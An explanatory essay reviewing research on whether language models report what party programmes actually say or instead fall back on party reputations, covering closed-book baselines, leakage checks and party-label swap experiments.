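# Do Language Models Report What Party Programmes Say or What Parties Are Known For?

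## Party programmes, party reputations and what a model can draw on

Before an election, most political parties publish a programme (also called a manifesto or platform) that states the policies they would pursue. Some programmes run past 150 pages, and many voters now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about parties. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models report party positions, quotes a figure of up to 13% of eligible voters using conversational AI during the 2024 British general election. A model can answer from the programme if someone has supplied it, from associations with the party that it picked up in training, or from web pages that it fetches while answering. When these sources agree, as they often do, the answer looks the same whichever one the model used.

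The programme and reputation of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German radical-right party, partly disagree. The party's public image centres on opposition to immigration. The news site Worldcrunch (2025) reported from an analysis of coded programmes that national identity took up only 9% of the AfD's programme for the February 2025 federal election, and that technology and infrastructure was the largest category in nearly all the parties' programmes. The Manifesto Project (2025), the research group that supplied the data, noted that migration and asylum dominated public debate that winter but were minor topics in the programmes. The AfD had kept its core issues (the national way of life, traditional values, opposition to the EU) while broadening its range, and it was more economically liberal than at any time since its foundation. The 9% covers only one category, and the core issues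 together must take up more, so the public image exaggerates part of the programme but is not false.

Suppose someone gives a model this programme and asks for a ten-sentence summary, and five of the sentences are about migration. Each of the five might match a real passage, but the proportions would fit the party's image better than its text. Nobody can tell from the summary alone whether the model weighed the whole document and selected what readers would most want to know, or whether the party's name set the theme and the document only supplied the details.

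### How a programme and a reputation come apart

Political scientists treat programmes as the best written record of what a party stands for. Volkens (2002) lists the reasons in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, the handbook for the Manifesto Project's coders. Programmes cover a wide range of issues. Party conventions usually ratify them, so they bind the whole party, not just a faction or leader. A new one appears before every election, so researchers can follow changes over time. Volkens also concedes that few voters read programmes and that the public learns about their content mostly through the mass media.

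A party's reputation is what voters, experts, media and websites generally believe it stands for, whether or not its programme agrees. If few people read the programme, that belief must come from other sources, such as news coverage, the party's conduct in office and its resemblance to similar parties abroad. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, describe immigration and European integration as the essence of the radical right's "brand". These parties have no common line on economics. They place the French Rassemblement National vaguely left of centre, and the AfD and the Spanish party Vox on the right. A single guess about tax policy based on the family name would therefore be wrong for at least one of these parties.

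Reputations also go out of date. The AfD became an anti-immigration party only between 2013 and 2017, according to the Manifesto Project, and has since widened its range of issues. The Christian Democrats (CDU) became more liberal under Angela Merkel and have since moved part of the way back. A new programme can make an old impression wrong, and voters who never read it have little occasion to correct that impression. Language models have a similar problem. Peters and colleagues warn that parties keep changing their positions after a model's training cutoff, while the model still answers from outdated knowledge.

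Delay is only part of the explanation, as parties may also leave unpopular positions out of their programmes on purpose. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) compared 235 programmes in 21 languages with the judgments of political scientists. The experts placed parties everywhere from strongly for decentralisation to strongly against it, but in the programmes almost every party favoured it. Environmental policy showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues suggest that parties may play down their less popular positions for strategic reasons and that the experts in effect correct for this. If so, a party's reputation is sometimes closer to its actual positions than its programme is.

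### Three yardsticks

Researchers need records of a party's programme and its reputation to check a model's answer against either. Three such records are in common use, and they measure different things.

The Manifesto Project measures the text of party programmes. Its coders split each programme into "quasi-sentences", each containing exactly one political idea, and assign each to a category. The 2002 handbook has 56 categories in seven policy areas. In Volkens's example, a party announces new initiatives in international policy and promises to promote peace, ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles, begin talks on removing nuclear bases, increase foreign aid and protect refugees. Of these seven quasi-sentences, three (43%) go under "Military: negative", two (29%) under "Internationalism: positive", and one each (14%) under "Peace" and "Freedom and Human Rights". The AfD's 9% is based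 on shares of this kind, which are a natural yardstick for a summary's emphasis.

However, coders skip section headings and the party leader's introduction, both of which a model will normally see. The 2002 list has no category for immigration, and the project's posts on the AfD count anti-migration statements under the national way of life. The percentages also look more precise than they are, because human coders often disagree. Benoit and colleagues cite an experiment in which several trained coders applied the scheme to the same texts and typically reached reliability scores of only 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement.

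Expert surveys measure how well-informed people perceive parties. For the latest Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the main European one, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries on policy scales. The questions are about the position of the party's leadership, and the experts are not given the programmes. Benoit and colleagues point out that respondents to surveys of this kind are told to use their overall knowledge of the parties, of which the programme is at most one component. The experts agree with one another fairly well. When Benoit and colleagues randomly split the respondents to an earlier survey into two halves and compared the average scores, the halves typically correlated at around 0.90. This agreement shows that experts share a picture of each party, but not that the picture comes from the programme.

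Official answers in voting advice applications fall between party programmes and party reputations. Tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer show users a list of policy statements and compare their answers with the parties'. For each statement, the data contain a party's stance (agree, neutral or disagree) and usually a short rationale. These answers are official texts, but they are separate from the programme. A party can take a stance on a question that its programme doesn't address, so a model's answer can match the Wahl-O-Mat and still have no basis in the document it was given. The answers also don't show which issues a party emphasises, since every statement counts as one item. The data are also incomplete. Peters and colleagues could use only 17 of 38 statements for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), a new German party, because the rest had no rationale.

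### Three routes into an answer

The first route is the context, the text given to the model for the task. When a user pastes in a programme and asks for a summary, the programme is the context.

Another is parametric knowledge, which is whatever the model can state without a document because it learned it in training, when the billions of numbers called its parameters were adjusted. Parametric knowledge of a party is not quite the same as the party's reputation, because the training data may well include its old programmes along with news stories, encyclopaedia entries and forum arguments. Still, there is reason to expect reputation to have a large influence. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, conclude that the positions a model assigns to parties from their names alone reflect the "reputational, rather than policy-based" side of party positioning.

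The remaining source is retrieval. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and add the pages they find to the context. Benoit and colleagues avoided the browser versions of the models in their study partly because live web searches make the output less replicable. Retrieved pages enter the context just as a supplied programme does, but they may describe the party's reputation instead. If a model fetches a newspaper profile of the AfD, for example, its answer can follow that profile closely and still misrepresent the party's programme.

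### Faithful answers and accurate answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied document and accurate if it agrees with the party's real position. Faithfulness and accuracy are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but all four combinations are possible. The table illustrates them with a party's minimum wage policy.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The party promises a higher minimum wage in its programme and means it. The answer reports the promise. | A researcher has replaced the promise with a rival party's call to abolish the minimum wage. The answer reports the call for abolition. |
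| **Unfaithful** | A researcher has deleted the passage on the minimum wage. The answer reports that the party wants a higher one, which is true. | The party used to oppose the minimum wage and now supports it in its new programme. The answer reports the old opposition. |

The bottom-left cell is awkward because a user would have no complaint about the answer. Peters and colleagues produced many such cases. They asked three models for party positions on statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, normally supplying the party's own rationale as evidence but withholding it in one condition. The prompt did not forbid outside knowledge. On the German statements, GPT-5.4 declined every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash generally acknowledged that the evidence was missing but in a good number of cases gave a position anyway, which matched the party's actual stance 93% of the time for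 Claude and 79% for Qwen. Guessing at random among the three possible stances would do far worse. They suggest that the match rates were likely high because both models' training ended close to the elections, so answering without evidence should produce more errors as a model ages.

A test that scored only accuracy would have counted most of those answers as correct. Accuracy is also harder to measure than faithfulness. Benoit and colleagues treat a party's true position as existing only in politicians' minds, so every measure of it, including expert surveys, is a proxy. A careful reader can check faithfulness with only the document. This is harder for summaries than for answers to single questions, because Peters and colleagues count omission as a breach of faithfulness and every summary omits nearly everything in the document. A summary therefore has to be judged on whether its omissions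 distort the document's proportions.

A model can use background knowledge when it reads a programme, as the Manifesto Project's human coders do. Volkens has them decide before they start which countries have a "special relationship" with the one they are coding, such as former colonies for Britain or the rest of Scandinavia for Sweden. A coder without that knowledge would put some sentences in the wrong category. Background knowledge is useful when it helps a reader work out what a passage means. It becomes a reputational stereotype when the reader applies the party's reputation where the document contradicts it or does not support it. For example, a reader needs background knowledge to understand a German party's promise to "keep the debt brake" as a promise to limit government borrowing. The reader would be relying on a stereotype if they added that promise to a programme that lacks it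 because parties of that kind usually make it.

Benoit and colleagues asked models to summarise what each programme said on a given issue. When the programme didn't cover the issue, GPT-4o tended to note this and then infer a position from the programme's overall ideological orientation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more often only noted the absence. Benoit and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether inferred positions are welcome. An inference from the rest of the programme still relies on the text, but a model could also infer the overall orientation from the party's name, and the wording of the summary would be the same.

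### The identification problem

Statisticians say that a quantity is not identified when different values of it would produce the same data. The source of a model's answer is often in that position. How strongly an answer *a* favours one source over the other depends on the ratio

P(*a* | the model used the programme) / P(*a* | the model used the reputation).

When a party's programme and reputation contain the same position, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, and researchers cannot tell from the answer which source the model used. Collecting more answers of this kind does not help. They need cases where the programme and reputation differ, or where they have made them differ.

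Benoit and colleagues use decentralisation as a case where party programmes and reputations diverge without any intervention. On most issues, their models' scores correlated with the experts' at between 0.87 and 0.92, about as high as two halves of an expert panel correlate with each other. This is encouraging for measuring party positions, but a model reproducing reputations could have achieved the same correlations. On decentralisation the correlation dropped, and the models' scores bunched at the favourable end of the scale, where the programmes are. Benoit and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were interpreting the text and not recalling positions from training.

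The argument is persuasive for decentralisation but harder to extend to immigration, where programmes and experts largely agreed, so the comparison cannot show whether a model follows the text or the reputation. Few parties are famous for their views on decentralisation, so a model may have had little reputation to draw on. It could follow the text there and still follow the reputation on the issues a party is best known for. This is a general weakness of natural divergences, because researchers cannot choose where they occur, and they may not occur on the issues where stereotypes are strongest. Experiments that change the party's name or the text are appealing because they let researchers create a divergence on the issues they choose.

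Even then, a departure from the programme does not prove that the model drew on the party's reputation, because models also miss things in long documents. When Benoit and colleagues had models score positions directly from full programmes instead of from summaries, the models reported far more often that they had too little information, although much of that information was in the text. A summary of the AfD's programme may therefore leave out its infrastructure policy because the document is long. Length cannot explain the omission, however, if the policy reappears when the same text carries another party's name.

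## Answers from the party's name compared with answers from its text

Researchers can learn something about where a model's answers come from without changing any names or texts. They ask the same question about a party twice, first with only the party's name (closed-book) and then with its programme in the context (open-book), and compare the answers.

The closed-book score is a baseline for the open-book score. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right from the party's name and 90 right with the programme, and none of the original 80 turns wrong, those 80 answers would have looked the same had the model ignored the document. Only the 20 questions it first got wrong test whether it used the text, and it corrected 10 of them. The remaining 10 are worth reading individually. If the model repeats its closed-book error when given the programme, a reputational stereotype is a likely cause, although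 a passage that is hard to find in a long document would have the same effect.

Peters and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, a condition that withheld the parties' rationales. Much of the other evidence comes from studies that tested models only closed-book or only open-book. Comparisons between these studies are rough because the parties, questions and models differ.

### Ranking parties by name alone

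Di Leo and colleagues ran the closed-book half on a large scale. For each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, they listed parties that had recently competed in a national election and formed every possible pair, including pairs from different countries. The longest list, for 2009, had 229 parties and gave 26,106 pairs. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data end in September 2021, and identified the parties only by their names, in the original languages, and their countries. For each pair, the model had to choose which party "was more right-wing" in the given year and reply only "Party 1" or "Party 2". Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues reproduce the prompt in *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*. They ran every comparison seven times and kept the most common answer. The repeated answers agreed about 93% of the time.

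A Bradley–Terry model then turned these thousands of either-or answers into a single scale. It assumes that each party *i* has a hidden position αᵢ, and that the chance of the language model calling party *i* the more right-wing of two depends only on the gap between the positions:

P(*i* is more right-wing than *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αᵢ − αⱼ)))

If two parties have equal positions, each has a 50% chance of being called more right-wing. A gap of 1 gives the party further to the right a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Statistical software finds the positions that best fit the recorded answers. Chess ratings use the same idea, with wins in place of "more right-wing" answers. The method yields distances between parties without asking the language model for a number.

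For 2009, GPT-3.5's scores correlated at 0.78 with expert placements, at 0.58 with voters' placements and at 0.44 with the Manifesto Project's standard left-right score, which Di Leo and colleagues took from the coded programmes. In every year with data for both, the correlation was higher with the experts (0.75 to 0.81) than with the programme scores (0.44 to 0.60). In a regression on 873 observations that used both to predict GPT-3.5's scores, the standardised coefficient was 1.74 for the experts and 0.23 for the programmes, so a party's coded programme added very little once the experts' view of the party was known. The conclusion that GPT-3.5's scores reflect reputation more than policy is based on these results.

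### Testing the reputational reading

A low correlation with programme scores could also mean that the scores are unreliable. Random error in the scores lowers any correlation with them, multiplying it by the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, even a model that reported every programme's true position would reach a correlation of only 0.71.

The standard score, which runs from −100 (far left) to 100 (far right), contains large errors. For the 2009 election, it puts the Communist Party of Greece at 70.59, which Di Leo and colleagues suspect is a typing mistake. Removing this party and one other Greek left-wing party raised the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the programme scores in Southern Europe from −0.11 to 0.55.

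The formula that combines the codes into a left-right score also matters. When Di Leo and colleagues switched to an index by Franzmann and Kaiser, which allows for issues on which nearly all parties agree, the model's correlation with the programme scores for 2009 rose from 0.45 to 0.69, not far below its 0.78 correlation with the expert scores. A third index, from the same coded programmes, had no correlation with the model's scores and correlated at −0.20 with the Franzmann and Kaiser index. The experts' scores correlated with the standard programme score at only 0.44 that year, about the same as the model's. Because the programme measures are so inconsistent, the gap between 0.78 and 0.44 is weak evidence about where GPT-3.5's answers come from.

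The results for a later model support the reputational reading better. Di Leo and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024. For 2009, its correlation with experts was 0.92, up from GPT-3.5's 0.78, but its correlation with the standard programme score hardly changed (0.45). The noisy programme score could again explain this, so 2019 is a fairer test, because the experts and the programme scores agreed much better that year (0.73). For 2019, the correlation with experts rose from 0.78 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4o, while the correlation with the programme scores rose only from 0.59 to 0.64. If the stronger model had mainly remembered more of what parties wrote, its agreement with the programmes should have risen more.

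Changes in GPT-3.5's left-right scores for parties between elections mostly had no detectable correlation with changes in any of the existing measures. An outdated or fixed picture of each party would produce this result, but changes in the existing measures also mostly did not track one another, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-3.5 in particular.

The other check used elections held after GPT-3.5's training had ended, so the model could not have seen those programmes. The scores it gave from party names alone still correlated with the coded programmes at about 0.5, much as they did for older programmes. Parties change slowly, so older information about a party helps predict what its new programme says. A correlation of 0.5 between a model's scores for a new programme and the coded text is therefore not enough to show that the model used the programme's text.

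### Which party, but not how much

Left-right position describes a party only coarsely, and a summary of its programme also depends on how much space each issue gets. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested what models can state about a party's emphasis on different issues when given only its name. The test covered the four largest parties in each of Japan and South Korea, and ten Manifesto Project categories such as welfare expansion, the military and environmental protection. They sorted each category's share of a party's programme into four levels: not a stated priority (below 1%), minor (1 to 5%), moderate (5 to 10%) or major (10% or more). On this scale, the AfD's 9% for national identity would count as moderate.

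Seven models, several of them released in 2025, answered two kinds of question without being given any document. The first was how much emphasis a named party placed on an issue. The second was which of a country's four parties emphasised the issue most and which least. Attia and Chudziak compared the results with the best constant answer, which is the highest score possible from giving the same reply every time.

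| Question | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four parties emphasises the issue most? | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Which emphasises it least? | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| How much does this party emphasise it? (exact level) | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| How much does this party emphasise it? (within one level) | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models were good at ordering parties but worse than a constant answer at placing them. Their advantage on "least" questions is smaller than it looks, because several parties often tie for last place and a random pick would be right 35.3% of the time. Some of the placement failures are refusals, since the instructions told models to say so if they were not confident. Claude Sonnet declined more than half of the items, but refusals made up only 13.8% of replies across all seven models. Excluding them raises accuracy to about 26%, still well below the 37.9%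 that a constant answer would score.

Models mostly erred by overstating how much priority a party gave an issue. They called an issue a moderate or major priority 72.2% of the time, but this was justified by the coded programmes for only 33.7% of the items. Even so, ranking the parties by these inflated levels identified the right party about as often as asking for the ranking directly (52.8% against 60.0% on the same cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely state what percentage of a programme is about welfare.

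Accuracy on the placement question rose to 95.6% in a rerun where the prompt stated the coded levels. This shows that the models could use the four-level scale. It doesn't show that they could answer from the programme's text, because the prompt contained the answer instead of the programme. Finding that welfare takes up 12% of a long document is much harder than repeating the word "major" from a short list.

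A model could correctly report that the Greens write more about the environment than the Conservatives from the parties' names alone. It would be difficult to get the proportions within one programme right that way. A general tendency to overstate issues cannot explain a lopsided summary, because a summary has limited room and cannot overstate every issue at once. The evidence covers only eight parties and English-language prompts, but Attia and Chudziak cite a 2026 study by Benoit and Laver that points the same way. In that study, models recovered parties' positions better than the emphasis parties place on issues.

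A closed-book baseline also depends on how the researcher asks. The same models do well or badly on the same facts depending on whether the question calls for a comparison or a level. Similarly, when Di Leo and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 four worked examples from the expert survey, its correlation with experts for 2009 fell from 0.78 to 0.44. If a poor closed-book prompt makes the baseline too low, the researcher will credit the document with knowledge that the model already had.

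### Scores from the programme itself

Benoit and colleagues tested answers from the text with 235 programmes from 35 elections between 1989 and 2019. They used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Each model first read a complete programme in its original language and wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words on a single issue. All three models then scored every summary on a seven-point scale, and could return no score if the summary stated no position.

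This gave up to nine scores per programme and issue. A second round added three worked examples to the scoring prompt, and the final estimate was the average of up to 18 scores. The examples included expert-survey scores, which might have pulled the results towards the experts, but correlations were essentially the same without the examples.

The table compares these averages with the expert surveys. The middle column gives the correlation between two random halves of an expert panel, which Benoit and colleagues treat as the highest correlation a model could reasonably reach. The last two columns show how often a summary by GPT-4o or Claude led to no score.

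| Issue | Models with experts | Experts with experts | No score (GPT-4o summary) | No score (Claude summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2% | 13% |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21% | 24% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 24% | 42% |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 3% | 16% |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1% | 12% |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1% | 20% |

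The models agreed with the experts more closely than the Manifesto Project's hand-coded scores did, although the human coders had worked from the same programmes. On taxes and spending, the hand-coded scores correlated with the experts' scores at below 0.6. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the limits of counting sentences, which ignores how strongly each sentence is worded. That is plausible, and the Greek communists' score of 70.59 shows that hand coding can go wrong in other ways too. However, a model that read the programme and filled the gaps from the party's reputation would also match the experts more closely than the hand-coded scores do.

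The missing scores give some reason to think that the models used the programmes' text. Most parties have a reputation on immigration, so a model answering from reputation would rarely leave that issue blank, yet 42% of the scores from Claude's immigration summaries are missing. A small pilot with 16 programmes also suggests this. When Benoit and colleagues had the models score the full programmes instead of summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with experts dropped from 0.79 to 0.52. The party's name was just as available in the full programme, so a model relying on the name should have done equally well. But Claude's correlation dropped less (0.67 to 0.59), and Gemini's barely changed (0.76 to 0.75).

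GPT-4o's summaries led to far fewer missing scores because, as described earlier, GPT-4o tended to infer unstated positions from a programme's general ideology. A party's reputation could most easily affect the scores at this step, but there is little sign that it did on decentralisation. Scores from GPT-4o's summaries correlated with the experts' scores at 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for Claude's. If GPT-4o had filled gaps accurately from each party's reputation, the scores from its summaries should have agreed with the experts more closely than those from Claude's. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4o's summaries also covered programmes that Claude's left unscored, and these may have been the hardest cases.

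### The case against leakage

Leakage occurs when a model uses remembered information in a test meant to measure reading. Benoit and colleagues discuss this risk at length and give three arguments that it did not affect their results.

Benoit and colleagues argue that the models could not have seen the summaries before, because other models had just written them. They also argue that the expert scores were not in the training data, and that their own seven-point scale differs from the surveys' scales, which makes copying unlikely. Di Leo and colleagues checked whether their own benchmarks might be in training data by searching 103 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They found mostly codebooks and dead links instead of usable data files.

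All this makes it unlikely that the models reproduced survey scores from memory. But a model can place a party where the experts do without having seen the survey, because newspapers and encyclopaedias describe the same reputations that the experts have in mind. Searching for data files cannot rule out that the model learned from those sources.

Benoit and colleagues also asked the chatbots whether they would draw on stored scores. Gemini gave a reassuring reply, which a footnote quotes in support. ChatGPT replied that it "cannot guarantee" that prior knowledge would stay out of its answers. Both replies are weak evidence, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own workings in the same way as any other text.

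The earlier argument about decentralisation is stronger. A model repeating what experts believe should have matched the experts on this issue too, but the scores leaned in favour of decentralisation, as the programmes do. Three other models with public weights (versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma) showed the same drop, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.45.

This argument has weaknesses besides the question of whether it carries over to issues that parties are famous for. The models' decentralisation scores matched the programmes in their general level but not closely in their ranking of parties. They correlated with the hand-coded scores for the same programmes at only 0.49, the same as with the experts' scores. They were also unstable. When Benoit and colleagues repeated the whole analysis about three months later with updated models, the new decentralisation scores correlated with the old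 ones at 0.69, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 on the other issues. Since nearly every programme favours decentralisation, the programmes differ little on this issue, and some of the models' disagreement with the experts may be noise. The low correlation with the experts is therefore not good evidence on its own that the models used the text, but the favourable tilt that their scores share with the programmes is good evidence of this.

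The last argument rests on a test of whether party names affected the scores. Some summaries began by naming the party, so the scoring model could have reacted to the name. Benoit and colleagues had Claude list every party name and abbreviation in GPT-4o's summaries, confirmed that each appeared word for word in the text, and replaced them with a neutral placeholder. GPT-4o then scored the masked summaries. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99 overall, and at no less than 0.95 on any issue. They call this "compelling evidence that leakage is not present".

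The correlation of 0.99 between scores before and after masking is compelling evidence about the scoring stage only. Of the 2,892 summaries, 1,412 (49%) contained a party name. The correlation covers 2,298 pairs of scores, so it must include many summaries that masking left unchanged and that would get nearly the same score both times. This inflates the correlation, though probably not by much. If half of the pairs had identical scores, the masked half would still need a correlation of about 0.98 to bring the total to 0.99.

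The more serious limit is that the check did not test the summarising stage. GPT-4o wrote its summaries from complete programmes that included the party's name. If the name made it describe a party's immigration policy as harsher than the text warranted, the harsher wording would remain in the summary after the name was masked, and the scores before and after masking would still match. The summarising stage also matters most to ordinary users, who ask for a summary and never see a seven-point score. To test it, a researcher would have to mask the party's name in the programme before the model reads it.

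### Texts newer than the model

Another way to exclude memory is to use texts that appeared after a model's training ended. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, collected 900 tweets that members of the US Congress had posted after September 2021, when the training data of the original GPT-4 end. They asked a range of models to place each tweet between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). For comparison, 597 people rated the same tweets, with about 20 people rating each tweet. Neither the models nor the people were told who had written the tweets.

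The best models' scores correlated with the average human rating at above 0.90. The models also picked up differences among tweets by members of the same party, which matters because a model could otherwise do well just by guessing whether the author was a Democrat or a Republican. The timing of the tweets rules out memorisation for GPT-4, but not for every model in the comparison, since some of the newer ones had training data running into late 2023.

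Le Mens and Gallego applied the same method to 18 British party programmes, feeding in one sentence at a time and averaging the scores. The prompt said only that the sentence came from a party manifesto. The programmes may well have been in the models' training data, but a single sentence about school funding reveals little about which party wrote it unless it names the party. The best models' scores again correlated at above 0.90 with the benchmark, this time a set of scores that political scientists had given the same sentences. This benchmark is a better test of reading than a survey about parties in general, and Le Mens and Gallego warn that scores from texts may differ from expert surveys because the inputs differ.

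In 2024, models could already identify political positions from a text without relying on a party's name or a memory of the document. But the tests included no competing cue, and a model that interprets an anonymous sentence well may still rely on the party's name when it appears on the cover page. The tests also differed from normal use because the models worked sentence by sentence. When Le Mens and Gallego submitted whole programmes in a single prompt, as a user asking for a summary would, the results were less accurate.

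### Agreement with experts as evidence

High agreement with experts shows that a model's scores are useful for measuring where parties stand. It is much less informative about whether the model used the programme, and a small calculation shows why. Let *P* be a party's position in its programme and *R* its position by reputation, both on the same scale with the same spread, and let ρ be the correlation between them across parties. Suppose the model's score is a mixture, (1 − *w*)*P* + *wR*, where *w* is the weight on reputation. If experts report reputations, the model's correlation with them is

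((1 − *w*)ρ + *w*) / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ).

When programme and reputation correlate at 0.9, a perfectly faithful model (*w* = 0) correlates with the experts at 0.90, an even mixture of programme and reputation at 0.97, and pure reputation at 1.00. Ordinary measurement error easily hides differences of this size. When programme and reputation correlate at only 0.5, the three values are 0.50, 0.87 and 1.00, which separates faithful reading from recall quite well. Immigration is closer to the first case and decentralisation to the second.

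Closed-book results on real data show that a model can reach correlations of around 0.9 with experts without being given a programme. In Di Leo and colleagues' left-right comparisons, GPT-4o worked from party names alone and its correlations with experts were between 0.89 and 0.93. The models in Benoit and colleagues' study were given whole programmes and reached 0.87 to 0.92 on their four best issues. These similar figures don't show that the programmes added nothing, because the two studies cover different parties and years, and a general left-right position is easier to recall than a stance on taxes or abortion.

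Replication with other models does not help with this problem. The DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma models reproduced the agreement with experts on taxes, social policy, immigration and the EU at 0.84 to 0.89, but they were trained on much the same public writing about parties, so they would share the same stereotypes. In a 2026 summary of the work, Benoit and colleagues go further, claiming in a heading that models can locate positions "Better Than Experts". Agreement with experts cannot establish that, because the experts are the standard of comparison.

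One test in the study does not use experts as the benchmark. Theories of coalition government predict that a coalition's agreed policy will fall between the positions of its member parties. In 23 coalition agreements, this held for 64% of the models' scores and 38% of the hand-coded ones. This result favours the models, but again, a model that placed a coalition by its members' reputations would pass the test.

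The evidence lacks a closed-book run, in which the same models would score the same 235 parties on the same six issues and seven-point scale from the party's name alone. This would be cheap, since the main open-book analysis cost about $1,100 and much of that went on feeding in long documents that a name-only run would not need. The interesting cases would be those where the closed-book score differs from the programme, because there the open-book score has to move towards one or the other.

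Even this would not fully isolate the effect of the name, because the open-book model would still receive both the name and the text. Separating their effects requires testing the same text with a different name or no name.

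## Changing or hiding the party's name

In a label swap, a researcher gives a model the same text several times and changes only the party name attached to it. Any systematic difference between the answers must therefore come from the label. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, the researcher repeats the swap over many texts and checks whether the answers keep moving in the same direction. Political scientists tried this on people before anyone used language models to read party programmes.

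### Human coders and party labels

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, asked whether coders' beliefs about a party affect how they judge sentences from its programme. They took 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian party programmes of 1986 to 2013 and removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language. They then randomly gave each statement either no party label or one of four: the Greens, the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) or the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The label was part of the sentence, so one coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" and another the same sentence beginning "We Greens". Ten coders each read all 200 statements and judged whether each was positive about immigration, negative,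 or neutral or unclear.

Coders were more likely to call a statement positive under the Green label and negative under the FPÖ label. The published abstract reverses the FPÖ result, but the coefficients are clear. The SPÖ and ÖVP labels had no detectable effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders fall back on the label when a statement is ambiguous. Many of the 200 statements are ambiguous, such as "Immigration will be clearly regulated", which could come from almost any party.

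Without random labels, the FPÖ's name would appear only on sentences that the FPÖ wrote, and nobody could separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording. Some statements also come from a party that readers might not expect. One statement in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's online appendix begins "We Freedomites", the FPÖ's term for its own people, and calls for the successful integration of foreigners already living in Austria. Someone who went by the FPÖ's reputation could easily misread it.

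### The same statements given to language models

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave the same statements and instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. A human coder who saw the same sentence under all five conditions would notice the manipulation. A model doesn't remember earlier prompts if each one starts a new session, so each model could label all 200 statements under every condition. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran everything ten times and kept the most common answer.

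Averaged over the four models, the Green label raised the share of "positive" answers by 13.9 percentage points and the SPÖ label raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ label lowered the share of "positive" answers by 15.9 points and raised the share of "negative" answers by 17.2. The ÖVP label made answers slightly more negative, but the effect was statistically clear only in analyses that allowed for differences between statements.

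Vallejo Vera and Driggers stress that the centre parties' labels affected the models but not the human coders. This contrast is fairly well supported for the SPÖ, but for the ÖVP it mostly reflects a difference in precision. The ÖVP effect was about 13% as large as the FPÖ effect in the models and about 11% as large in the human coders, but the human estimates were too noisy to distinguish such a small effect from zero.

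*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), the published version of the study, added two tests. In the first, the prompt told the models to ignore the party. The labels still affected the answers, and the Green and SPÖ labels made them even more positive than under the original prompt. The second test used 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive matters. On these statements, the models did not treat the parties differently.

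The models therefore used the party label when the party had a well-known position, and Austrian immigration policy is close to the worst case. If this carries over to summaries, a model might distort the AfD's migration policy because of the party's name but report its infrastructure policy correctly.

### Why the Green label adds 13.9 points or 45.6

The 2024 version of the study gives a second figure for the Green label, a 45.61-point increase in the chance of a "positive" answer. Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared it with a 22-point increase for human coders and concluded that labels affect models more. The 2025 version keeps the 13.9 figure and drops the 45.61. Both figures come from the same 4,000 labels.

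The difference lies in the regression. It assumes that each statement has a position on a hidden scale from negative to positive, and that a label moves it along this scale by an amount *b*. A statement is likely to count as positive once it passes a cut-point *c*:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* − *b*))

Without a label, *b* is 0. The published coefficients reproduce both results.

| Specification | *b* (Green label) | *c* | "Positive" without a label | "Positive" with the Green label |
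|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statements start at the same point | 0.56 | 0.33 | 42% | 56% |
| Each statement has its own starting point | 2.19 | 1.78 | 14% | 60% |

With one starting point for all statements, the regression gives the average effect over the whole set. Many of the 200 statements are so clear that hardly any label could change the answer, which lowers the average. With separate starting points, the calculation gives the effect on one statement in the middle of the scale. The same coefficients imply that the models would call this statement neutral 77% of the time without a label. So 13.9 is the better guide to how far labels would distort a whole set of coded statements, while 45.6 shows how much a label can change the answer for a sentence that could be read either way.

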